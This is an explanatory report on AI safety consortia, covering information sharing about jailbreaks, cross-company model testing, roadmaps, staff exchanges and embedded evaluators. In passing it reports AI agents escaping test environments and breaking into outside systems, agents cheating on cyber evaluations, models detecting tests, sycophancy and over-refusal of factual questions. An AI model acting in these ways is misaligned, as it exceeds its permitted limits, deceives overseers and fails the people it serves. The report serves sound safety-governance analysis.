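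Sharing is voluntary. The forum spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. During that time it also briefed researchers at other members on jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users. Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member must respond to a warning or whether anyone follows up.

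### What members have changed

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Its *Progress Update* says this "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer, but it names no company that fixed a fault or changed a procedure as a result. The forum had also used shared information to develop guidance and test datasets for requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and it planned to try sharing information with other leading AI developers.

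Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework for managing severe risks, including advanced cyber threats, according to a technical report by the forum. Company practice has changed since 2023, but the forum was only one of several influences. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and companies promised governments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to write one. The forum also requires applicants to disclose guidelines for managing risks, so it selects companies that already do some of this work.

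The AI Safety Fund provides the clearest example of funded research entering company practice, because the fund, the result and the user are all public. The $12 million fund is backed by the forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from the nonprofit SecureBio that measures whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Anthropic has reported results on the test in its safety documents for successive Claude models, and OpenAI has used virology questions from SecureBio in its own assessments. This repeated use before release counts as adoption, though members might have used the test without the forum.

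The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The forum now manages the remaining money. This may help researchers choose questions that developers need answered, but it gives companies more influence over research into their own products.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models without going through the forum. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published their results on 27 August.

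| Tester | Models from the other company | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including weapons development. |
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | The Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's conflicting ones, but o3 and o4-mini generally resisted jailbreaks better. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. |

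Anthropic found some sycophancy in every Anthropic and OpenAI model it tested except o3. OpenAI's release checks did not cover sycophancy when the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so a competitor's tests could have filled a known gap. The results are less reliable for ranking the models, because each team knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them.

OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 had improved on sycophancy, false statements and resistance to misuse. But it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, only weeks after the testing, and both companies were already working on these problems, so little of the improvement can have come from the exercise.

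The exercise covered only released models, so a rival's warning could lead to a fix in a later version but could not stop the original release. Felstead considers a body like the forum suited to broad principles and some exchange of information, whereas two companies working directly can make binding commitments and share technical expertise. The two companies can also stop whenever they like, and other developers may learn nothing from work they keep private.

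### A jailbreak that reached the White House

Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the forum's agreement before they dealt with a serious finding in June 2026. Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Its researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The jailbreak gave access to information that could be used in a cyberattack. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary.

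The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or its underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of the dispute. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether that request prompted the tests. White House adviser David Sacks claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow.

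In these accounts, the companies dealt directly with each other and with officials. An airline that contributes data to ASIAS knows that the FAA cannot use it for punishment, but Anthropic had no such protection when Amazon's finding reached the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the government's response could make AI companies less open with officials. A week before Jassy's call, Meserole had asked Congress for clearer rules for information that companies volunteer to agencies.

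One argument for fewer protections in AI is that officials need to know about any fault that puts the public in immediate danger, and may have to act against the company. Aviation protects voluntary reports but leaves the FAA free to ground aircraft on other evidence. AI companies and agencies would need to agree on a similar arrangement before the next serious finding.

The dispute was also about how severe the jailbreak was, and there was no common scale for judging this. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been developing with partners. By 10 November the forum had released its own, with similar categories. The forum's scale scores a cyber jailbreak on how much the technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*,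 likened it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes version 1.0 as preliminary and invites comments until 21 December 2026. The forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the scale in statements, but none of the statements commits a company to fixing a high-rated jailbreak by a deadline. In early December 2026 the forum therefore had a shared method, but it was still several steps from having an equivalent of a CAST measure, which airlines apply and analysts track.

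### What airlines had that AI companies lack

Airlines share a strong interest in avoiding crashes, because one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. Many also fly the same types of aircraft, so a fault found at one may exist at another. AI companies have some of the same shared interest. In an internal test at OpenAI, models with reduced safeguards escaped their controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

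But an AI company can also gain from a rival's failure. The June export controls applied only to Anthropic's models, and an official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 could turn to a competitor. Companies' interests align more closely when the threat comes from outside. In adversarial distillation, for example, an outsider trains a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Meserole treats this as a security problem because the copy can lack the original's safeguards. Distillation also threatens members' profits, so the forum has a commercial reason to give it priority over faults in members' own products.

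The FAA certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and can ground a fleet. AI companies have no equivalent US regulator. Many have voluntary arrangements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the June order relied on export law that Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, considered poorly suited to publicly available AI. European Union law comes closer, since it requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that three of the forum's members plan a standards authority without government oversight.

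Aviation accidents are also countable. A crash is difficult to hide, investigators look for its cause, and airlines know how many flights they operate. But AI companies may learn of serious incidents long before anyone else. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions. OpenAI appears to have known about one of them for months before disclosing it. Another occurred during testing by UK AISI, so these incidents also happen outside companies.

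Even with full disclosure, three incidents would be too few to calculate a useful accident rate. AI companies would also have to agree on what to divide by, such as conversations, completed tasks or hours of unsupervised work. Near misses are a more promising measure, as they were in aviation. Members could record how many serious jailbreaks they learn of through the forum, how many they fix and how long each fix takes. The forum could publish the totals every year without naming a company or revealing how any jailbreak works.

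## Shared challenge reports and research roadmaps

A challenge report is a document in which a consortium's members list the unsolved problems they agree matter most. Some reports also set targets and dates. They cover what no member can do yet, whereas forums mostly deal with things that at least one member already knows, such as a jailbreak it has found.

### How a list of problems could speed adoption

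Researchers often pick problems because they are interesting or easy to publish. If developers and agencies list what they need, a university group can work on a method that engineers have asked for and have a reason to try. Suppliers can also use the list, because they have to invest before they have customers. For example, a firm that sells tools for monitoring AI agents would like to know what developers will need by the time its next product is ready. Funders and agencies can refer to the same list when they choose between grant proposals or write purchasing contracts.

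How useful the document is depends on how specific it is.

| Type of document | What it contains | What readers can do with it | How to judge it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of topics | Open problems, usually grouped by theme | See which areas experts think are relevant | Difficult, because almost any new paper counts as progress |
| Ranked list | The same problems in order of importance or urgency | Decide what to fund first | Check whether the top items received more money or staff |
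| Roadmap | Measurable targets with dates | Design a product or plan an investment around a known requirement | Check whether anyone met each target on time |

Members can agree most easily on a list of topics, since each can add its own concern. Ranking the topics means telling some members that theirs will have to wait. For a roadmap, members also have to agree on how to measure success, and discussing dates may reveal something about their own plans.

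### The semiconductor roadmaps

The US chip industry's trade association drew up its first national roadmap in 1992. Associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later joined, and the first full edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) appeared in 1999. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credits SEMATECH with helping to prompt the international roadmap. SEMATECH itself took shape largely through roadmapping workshops held before and during its first year.

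The ITRS organised its tables by chip generation, which it defined by the spacing of the metal lines in a memory chip. Each generation reduced that spacing by about 30%, which roughly halved the area a circuit needed (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The 2001 edition projected 130 nanometres for that year, 90 for 2004, 65 for 2007 and 45 for 2010.

Separate working groups covered lithography (printing patterns on silicon), wiring, testing and other parts of manufacturing. Their members came from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories. Each group worked out what its part of the process would have to achieve for the next generation of chips to work. The lithography group, for example, specified how precisely a machine must line up one printed layer with the next. Because every group planned for the same generations, a company making one machine could see what the other machines would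 be able to do when each generation arrived.

The groups coloured each target to show how close the industry was to meeting it. White meant factories already had a workable solution, yellow meant engineers knew of one, and red meant nobody did. Engineers used the term "red brick wall" for the years in which red targets piled up. Around 2000, for example, the insulating layer under a transistor's gate was becoming so thin that current leaked through it, and the industry had no proven replacement. Intel began mass-producing a hafnium-based replacement in 2007. Researchers could see from a red target what performance the industry would need and in what year.

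In addition to the document, SEMATECH agreed on performance targets with equipment makers, then signed contracts with them to build machines that met those targets, according to CSIS. The contracts helped pay for the next generation of tools. By the early 1990s SEMATECH was also holding more than 200 meetings a year on manufacturing technology, which gave staff from different chipmakers their first forum for agreeing on what they wanted from suppliers.

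Some of the forecasts were badly wrong. The 2001 edition projected processor clock speeds of more than 20 gigahertz by 2016, but heat stopped the rise and most processors still ran below 5 gigahertz. Roadmaps from around 2000 listed extreme ultraviolet lithography as a candidate for production before 2010, but chipmakers did not use it in volume until about 2019. The working groups could correct such mistakes because they revised the tables regularly. SEMATECH also updated its operating plan every year, and CSIS thinks a government contract that fixed targets years ahead would very likely have broken up the consortium.

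It is hard to tell how much the roadmaps accelerated progress. Chipmakers had been shrinking circuits at a fairly steady pace for decades before 1992, and the roadmaps' tables partly extended that trend. Competition mattered too, since companies tried to reach each generation before the date in the roadmap. There is stronger evidence that the roadmaps helped companies coordinate, because chipmakers and dozens of suppliers had to have compatible technology ready at about the same time.

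### Why the international roadmap ended

The 2015 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), published in 2016, was the last. By then only four companies made the most advanced processors, down from about 20 in the early 2000s. Each was large enough to tell equipment makers directly what it needed, and had less reason to discuss its plans with the other three. Shrinking transistors had also become slower and more expensive, so a single measure of size no longer described progress well. The US trade association withdrew, and the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, started a successor that covers whole computing systems as well as chips.

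The AI industry today looks more like the chip industry of 2016 than of 1992. A handful of companies develop the most capable models, build many of their own safety tests, and can deal privately with outside evaluators. A public roadmap would therefore be less useful to them than to universities, smaller developers and agencies, which cannot see what the leading companies will need next. But only the leading companies know enough about their unreleased models to write some of the targets, so they would do much of the work for others' benefit.

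### The two Singapore Consensus reports

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference that Singapore hosted on 26 April 2025. An eight-member committee of academics wrote the first draft, using the International AI Safety Report and research agendas from UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, NIST and others. The committee sent the draft to everyone at the conference and revised it over several rounds of comments to find points of broad agreement. The process did not produce a ranking. Contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher who supported a priority did not commit OpenAI to working on it.

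The organisers published a second edition in July 2026, after another conference in May.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | More than 100 people from 11 countries | More than 100 people from 13 countries |
| Committee | Eight academics | 14 members, including academics, a Singaporean official and the director of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
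| Other material | A glossary, and examples of research that competitors might share | Priorities grouped by policy area, and a companion report on managing AI agents |

Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI, including risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means finding out what a system might do and how likely it is to cause harm. Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it and verifying the result. Control means monitoring the system afterwards and stepping in when necessary. In 2025, societal resilience, or how well society copes when prevention fails, was a subsection of control. The organisers made it a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

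The second edition also gives more attention to deliberate misuse, to models whose weights anyone can download, and to models that can detect when they are being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The companion report draws on input from leading developers about what they already do, so it is closer to current practice than the main report.

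The 2026 edition groups its priorities by policy area, which makes it easier for officials to use. A consumer protection agency, for example, can turn to the entry on mental health, which calls for ways to measure and prevent sycophancy. A roadmap would also have to state what existing tests for sycophancy can do and how much they need to improve.

Both editions identify directions for research, but neither is a roadmap in this sense, because they don't assign each direction to an organisation or set a date for finishing it. For biological and chemical weapons, the 2026 edition lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as a priority but leaves others to work them out. The only visible follow-up to the 2025 list was another conference and a new list. The 2026 summary of changes describes what happened in AI over the previous year without rating progress on the 2025 priorities.

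### Turning a priority into a target

One of the 2025 priorities is to find the best ways of "translating research findings into evaluation protocols that can be standardised across different organisations". Few people would disagree, and almost any paper on testing could count as a contribution. A hypothetical roadmap target might be:

*By 31 December 2027, five laboratories, at least three of them independent of any AI developer, will use a common protocol to test the same three models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The laboratories' scores for each model will fall within 5 percentage points of one another. UK AISI will organise the trial and publish the results. Current status: red.*

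This version has a measure, a date and an organisation that would have to explain a failure. To write it, members would also need to know how far apart the laboratories' scores are now. If the usual difference is 6 points, the target is trivial, and if it is 40, two years may not be enough.

Even with a target this specific, the protocol would have to specify how much computing power a model can use and whether a solution obtained by cheating counts. Otherwise, two laboratories could run the same tasks and get very different scores. UK AISI has found that giving AI agents more computing power changes their measured abilities and even how fast the leading models seem to be improving. It also found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

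A measurable target can also direct effort to the wrong thing. Five laboratories might get similar results on a test that poorly predicts what a criminal could do with the model. Developers might also train their models to do well on the test, a risk the *Singapore Consensus* recognises when it calls for keeping evaluation materials secure and up to date. Chip engineers had an easier task because the width of a line on silicon can be measured just as reliably after it becomes a target.

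Target dates are also hard to set. In one of UK AISI's sets of cyber tests, the length of task that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, so a December 2027 target could turn out to be far too late. An AI roadmap could tie its deadlines to capabilities instead, for example by requiring a working protocol before any developer releases a model that can complete a certain attack without help. The chip roadmaps similarly tied requirements to generations, although chipmakers could predict much better when the next generation would arrive.

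### UK AISI's call for urgent practices

UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which the UK government published on 12 October, focuses on the technical practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent. It draws on three years of testing advanced models and on work with partners in industry and government. UK AISI argues that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially now that risks appear while a model is still in development, too early for a check just before release to catch them in time.

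UK AISI proposes to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Developing a practice first lets companies try it on their own systems and find out what fails before anyone settles the wording of a standard. The institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", so companies can help write a practice without agreeing to follow it.

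In the same month, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a more detailed document on one part of the problem. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
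| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check that the monitors work and are secure |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; limit or shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

The agencies also define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. If companies adopted this definition, they could begin to count incidents in the same way. They would still need targets, such as how quickly a monitor should detect an incident or how soon a company must notify the government.

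UK AISI's approach is voluntary partly because of its legal position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. This gives it a reason to avoid demands that could lead them to withdraw access. But the institute can move faster than legislation, and engineers may speak more openly if their comments will not immediately become rules.

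Ministers have said they may legislate. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech given on the day UK AISI's paper appeared, the UK's AI minister promised to legislate "wherever necessary". A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in the UK's approach, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. If Parliament fills those gaps, it will need technical definitions and methods, and the practices UK AISI has already worked out with industry would be an obvious source. Developers who expect legislation therefore have a reason to take the voluntary work seriously.

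### Who decides what goes on the list

Critics of joint agendas worry that members will choose problems that are convenient for them. An AI company might prefer research on outside threats to research on how to detect when its own employees ignore a failed safety test. The company can suggest so many other topics that the awkward one never gets funded, without having to argue against it.

The semiconductor industry had this problem in a milder form. Some employees whom member companies sent to work at SEMATECH for a fixed period promoted pet projects from their own firms that had little to do with the consortium's strategy. According to CSIS, SEMATECH set up an investment council with open financial rules and strategic guidelines to limit the competition for contracts. The council dealt with rivalry between members but was not meant to represent outsiders. Everyone on SEMATECH's technical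 advisory boards came from a member company, and the Pentagon's research agency had only a non-voting seat on the main board.

Chipmakers could also set roadmap targets that others would have to pay to meet. The ITRS scheduled a move to 450-millimetre silicon wafers for 2012. The larger wafers promised chipmakers a lower cost per chip, but equipment makers would have had to redesign their machines, and many doubted they would recover the cost. The industry never made the switch. Equipment makers could refuse to invest, but members of the public who bear the risks of AI have no comparable way to reject a badly chosen safety agenda.

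Defenders of joint agendas reply that independent chairs and open drafting can limit companies' influence. The first Singapore Consensus is reasonable evidence for this. Academics controlled the draft, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the more than 100 people who could comment. The industry had a more direct role in 2026, when Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum joined the committee, which also included Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The second edition still includes topics that could be awkward for developers, such as secure access for independent testers and how people can verify the AI systems that companies now use to oversee other AI.

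Consensus can weaken an agenda even if nobody captures it. A committee seeking broad agreement tends to keep topics that everyone can accept and describe the contentious ones in general terms. The *Singapore Consensus* also highlights "areas of mutual interest", research that developers would want to share anyway. These are sensible starting points but may not be where the danger is greatest. The report excludes policy research, so it could not prioritize the question of how to make companies use existing methods.

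Who receives the draft also matters. The 2025 draft went to people at the conference, whereas NIST has published early "zero drafts" of AI standards for anyone to comment on. A consortium could go further by publishing the topics it rejected and its reasons. Readers could then see if a company had kept an awkward problem off the list, which they can't learn from the finished document.

### Whether AI challenge reports have changed anything

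The most promising case is the research agenda that UK AISI published in May 2025. According to AISI's record of its work, its Alignment Project, a research fund with several partners, announced its first 60 grants and a total budget of £27 million in February 2026. This timing is consistent with the agenda directing money, but UK AISI has not said that it chose the grants from the agenda, and it might have supported similar work without publishing one. Because UK AISI both wrote the agenda and helped to run the fund, the case is also weak evidence that a list written by many organisations, most of which control no shared budget, would direct funding.

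Tracing funding to the Singapore Consensus would be even harder. Its first draft borrowed from the agendas of UK AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, so if one of those organisations later paid for research on a listed topic, it might only have been following its own earlier plan. A grant call that cited the report would be better evidence, as would a company moving staff to a listed problem it had previously neglected.

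The international network of government AI institutes has made more progress with guidance. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026 and is still collecting open questions about how to evaluate agents. Many of the people who write this guidance also work for bodies that test models, so they could apply it without persuading a separate organisation. If two institutes changed their procedures to match the guidance, that would be evidence of adoption.

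Changes in practice have sometimes followed incidents rather than roadmaps. In 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations during one of UK AISI's cyber tests. UK AISI then published a report, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. By then, secure infrastructure for testing models had been among the 2025 Singapore priorities for more than a year, but its main purpose was to let outsiders examine a model without stealing it or exposing a company's secrets.

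## Exchanging staff between universities, companies and agencies

A company can learn from a roadmap which safety test it will need, but it also needs someone who knows how to run the test. Consortia can spread this knowledge through a talent exchange, in which one member temporarily places staff with another member or in the consortium itself.

### Why know-how travels with people

Much technical skill is hard to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found no group that had built a working laser from published papers alone. The groups that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working one, and learned details that the papers left out, such as how short certain wires had to be.

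AI tests have similar gaps. A paper can describe the tasks and the scoring, but the engineer running the test has to notice when an agent failed because a tool crashed, or passed because it cheated. People learn to spot this largely by reading many records of what agents did, preferably with an experienced colleague. But software is much easier to copy than a laser. A consortium that publishes working code and annotated examples can teach others a good deal without exchanging staff, so exchanges are most useful for teaching judgement and for adapting a method to a company's own systems.

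A returning employee also knows which team runs the release checks and who can change them, and their colleagues already trust their work. An academic with the same method might spend months trying to get a meeting.

### One placement from selection to use

Suppose an AI company sends an engineer to a consortium for nine months to help write a common protocol for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The first risk is that the company sends someone it can easily spare, because her manager loses an engineer for most of a year while any benefit goes to the company as a whole. If she isn't very good, the protocol will be worse, and her colleagues are unlikely to take her advice to change how they work when she returns.

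At the consortium, she and engineers from rival companies try the protocol on several models and compare their scores. If her company's lawyers have told her to say nothing about its unreleased models or existing tests, she can contribute little. She also has a conflict of interest, because she could favour tasks that suit her employer's models. Engineers from other members can review her choices to check for this.

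When a company employee returns from an exchange, her old team may no longer exist. If the company moves her to a product team, she will probably never use what she learned. If she joins the team that tests models before release, she can adapt the protocol she learned to their software and run it beside their existing checks, but it will last only if the staff keep using it after she moves on. She might also leave for a competitor, which would spread the method further but make her old employer less willing to send anyone else.

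### SEMATECH's assignees

SEMATECH depended heavily on assignees, employees whom member companies lent to it for a fixed period, usually two years. It had 197 of them in September 1989, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Of these, 181 worked in the operating divisions, where they filled 51% of the positions. Each of the 14 member companies had sent between 3 and 27 people, roughly in proportion to its payments to the consortium. By March 1991 the operating divisions had 212 assignees in management and technical jobs, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991). The consortium probably had about 200 assignees in all in the mid-1990s, since Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control* gives a workforce of more than 800, about a quarter of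 them assigned by members.

SEMATECH took several steps to avoid getting weak staff. It asked for people with five to ten years of relevant experience who ranked in the top 10 to 15% of their field. Its managers wrote job descriptions, read applicants' résumés and interviewed them before deciding where they would fit. SEMATECH also promised not to hire an assignee permanently without the employer's consent, because companies would not send their best engineers if they expected to lose them. Member companies kept paying their assignees' salaries and SEMATECH reimbursed the companies, so engineers did not have to take a pay cut.

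One company screened seven applicants for each person it put forward. SEMATECH rejected only a handful, and about a tenth of the applicants turned down its offers, some because they or their spouses did not want to move. GAO reviewed a random sample of 20 assignees' files, four of them for people who had joined before SEMATECH kept interview rating forms. Of the other 16 people, 10 had received at least one "outstanding" rating and six had received none. Five of those six had joined during a few months of rapid expansion, which suggests that SEMATECH lowered its standards when it needed people quickly.

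The engineers were wary of one another at first. William Spencer, SEMATECH's former chief executive, recalled one whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", according to the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*. He said this changed once people saw that their companies had been working separately on the same problems and could save time and money by solving them together. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports that members told auditors they had often been protecting similar trade secrets. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore partly credited legislation for the greater openness. He said in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that fear of antitrust law had kept chipmakers from talking openly until Congress let them discuss matters related to SEMATECH.

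AT&T supplied SEMATECH with a memory chip design but considered the technology proprietary, so the consortium could not share data about the manufacturing process with other members. IBM supplied a different chip and temporarily sent staff from its Vermont factory to help SEMATECH learn how to make it, so people carried know-how into the consortium as well as out of it.

GAO interviewed seven executives from SEMATECH member companies in 1990 and 1991, and five called contact through assignees the most effective way to transfer technology. One preferred workshops and seminars, and another preferred written reports. All seven sat on SEMATECH's technical advisory board, so they had some stake in its success.

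The assignees' own experience was more mixed. By June 1989, 41 had left SEMATECH. Only 12 had completed their assignments and returned to their companies, and eight had retired or resigned from those companies. But the programme was still young, and the 41 included eight people on temporary assignments and nine from the start-up team in California who had not wanted to relocate. Auditors later interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who returned between June 1990 and May 1991. Fourteen rated their time at SEMATECH as valuable or very valuable, and 13 said the same of its effect on their careers at their companies. The auditors chose only from people who had returned, so they would have missed anyone who found no suitable job at their company and left.

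Spencer considered engineers' return to their companies especially important. He said companies had to give returning engineers a promotion, a bonus or some other recognition, or the best ones tended to go to competitors. Even a well-placed engineer might have to wait to use a new technique, since some equipment made sense only when the company next built a factory. AI companies release models often enough for a returning engineer to use a method within months. But the method could go out of date during a two-year assignment, so AI placements probably need to be shorter.

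### Students and graduates as carriers

Companies can also acquire research by hiring the people who did it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has tried to encourage this through two programmes in which companies join university research centres. Since the 1970s it has supported Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers, where members' fees pay for much of the work, and since 1985 it has also supported the larger Engineering Research Centers.

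In the 1990s the research institute SRI International surveyed companies that belonged to the Engineering Research Centers. In a 2002 analysis, Irwin Feller, Catherine Ailes and David Roessner found that companies joined mainly for new ideas and know-how, and less for specific products or processes. More companies picked up ideas from a centre than hired its students, but supervisors generally thought the graduates they hired were better prepared than comparable recruits. This could partly be because the centres attracted stronger students. The survey answers also came largely from employees who dealt with the centre and had a reason to defend their company's membership.

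At the Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers, independent evaluators survey members every year and interview companies that leave. An AI consortium could benefit from similar exit interviews, because a company that has stopped paying has less reason to hold back criticism of research it never used.

Safety researchers who want to work in industry have many openings. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20% into academia, whereas the two shares were almost equal in 2011. The Stanford Center for AI Safety advertises the chance to recruit from its more than 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as a benefit of membership. A new graduate may know a method better than anyone else at the company, but has less influence than a returning assignee over whether the company adopts it. Permanent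 hiring also leaves universities with fewer experienced researchers to train the next group.

Joint appointments let people work for two organisations at once. Marco Pavone, a faculty affiliate of the Stanford centre, is also a research scientist at Nvidia. The centre also offers visiting scholar posts to its higher-paying corporate members. Someone who works at both a university and a company every week can pass on findings continuously, but the university has to make sure they don't steer students towards problems that mainly benefit the company.

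### Moving AI staff into government

Governments have several ways to borrow technical staff, which differ mainly in who may take part and who pays.

| Route | Who moves | Usual length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff move between US federal agencies and universities, state and local governments or eligible nonprofits | Up to two years, with a possible two-year extension | The two organisations negotiate |
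| Public-Private Talent Exchange | Staff move between the US Defense Department and companies | Three months to two years, with possible extensions up to four years in all | The home employer |
| US Tech Force | Early-career technologists join federal agencies, alongside some managers from partner companies | About two years | The government pays the early-career recruits |
| UK AISI | Researchers join on secondment or fixed-term contracts, and some academics keep their university posts | Varies | Depends on the agreement |

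A university researcher could join NIST under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and later return to their old job, but an engineer from an AI company could not use this route. In December 2025, the US government launched the Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists. Technology companies agreed to help train participants and consider them for jobs afterwards. The programme is meant to modernise government technology in general, so many participants will have little to do with AI safety. In the UK, Yarin Gal kept his academic post at Oxford while serving as the first research director of the government team that later became UK AISI.

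Pay is a serious obstacle. The Tech Force advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000, and UK AISI offered about £65,000 to £145,000 for technical jobs in 2025. That year Anthropic advertised many of its US research jobs at more than $300,000, excluding shares. An American engineer who took two years' leave from such a job to join the Tech Force could lose at least $200,000.

An agency can try to match the outside salary, as the NSF does for many of the academics it borrows. The NSF's inspector general estimated that using 184 of them instead of permanent federal staff cost an extra $6.7 million in 2012, or about $36,000 each. The home employer could instead keep paying the salary, as under the Defense Department's scheme. This removes the pay cut, but an engineer who tests AI models for the government would then be paid by a company whose models the agency might test.

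There is little evidence on whether these schemes change what agencies or companies do. Congress's auditors reported in 2022 that the federal personnel office lacked complete and accurate data even on how many people used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A useful evaluation would follow people for a year or two after they return and record which methods they brought back and whether anyone else uses them.

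### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This resembles a staff exchange, but the evaluators examine the company's work and report on it to the public, rather than learning a method to use at their home organisation.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation, argued for the practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). As UK AISI has also argued, tests shortly before release come too late. Some of the worst risks could arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. The Hugging Face incident, for example, began in an internal test. Outsiders who see only the finished model also cannot check whether the company's monitoring covers all internal use.

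Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

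METR published its first assessment under the new terms on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data, such as figures on computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

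Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions and to publish its main conclusions about risk.

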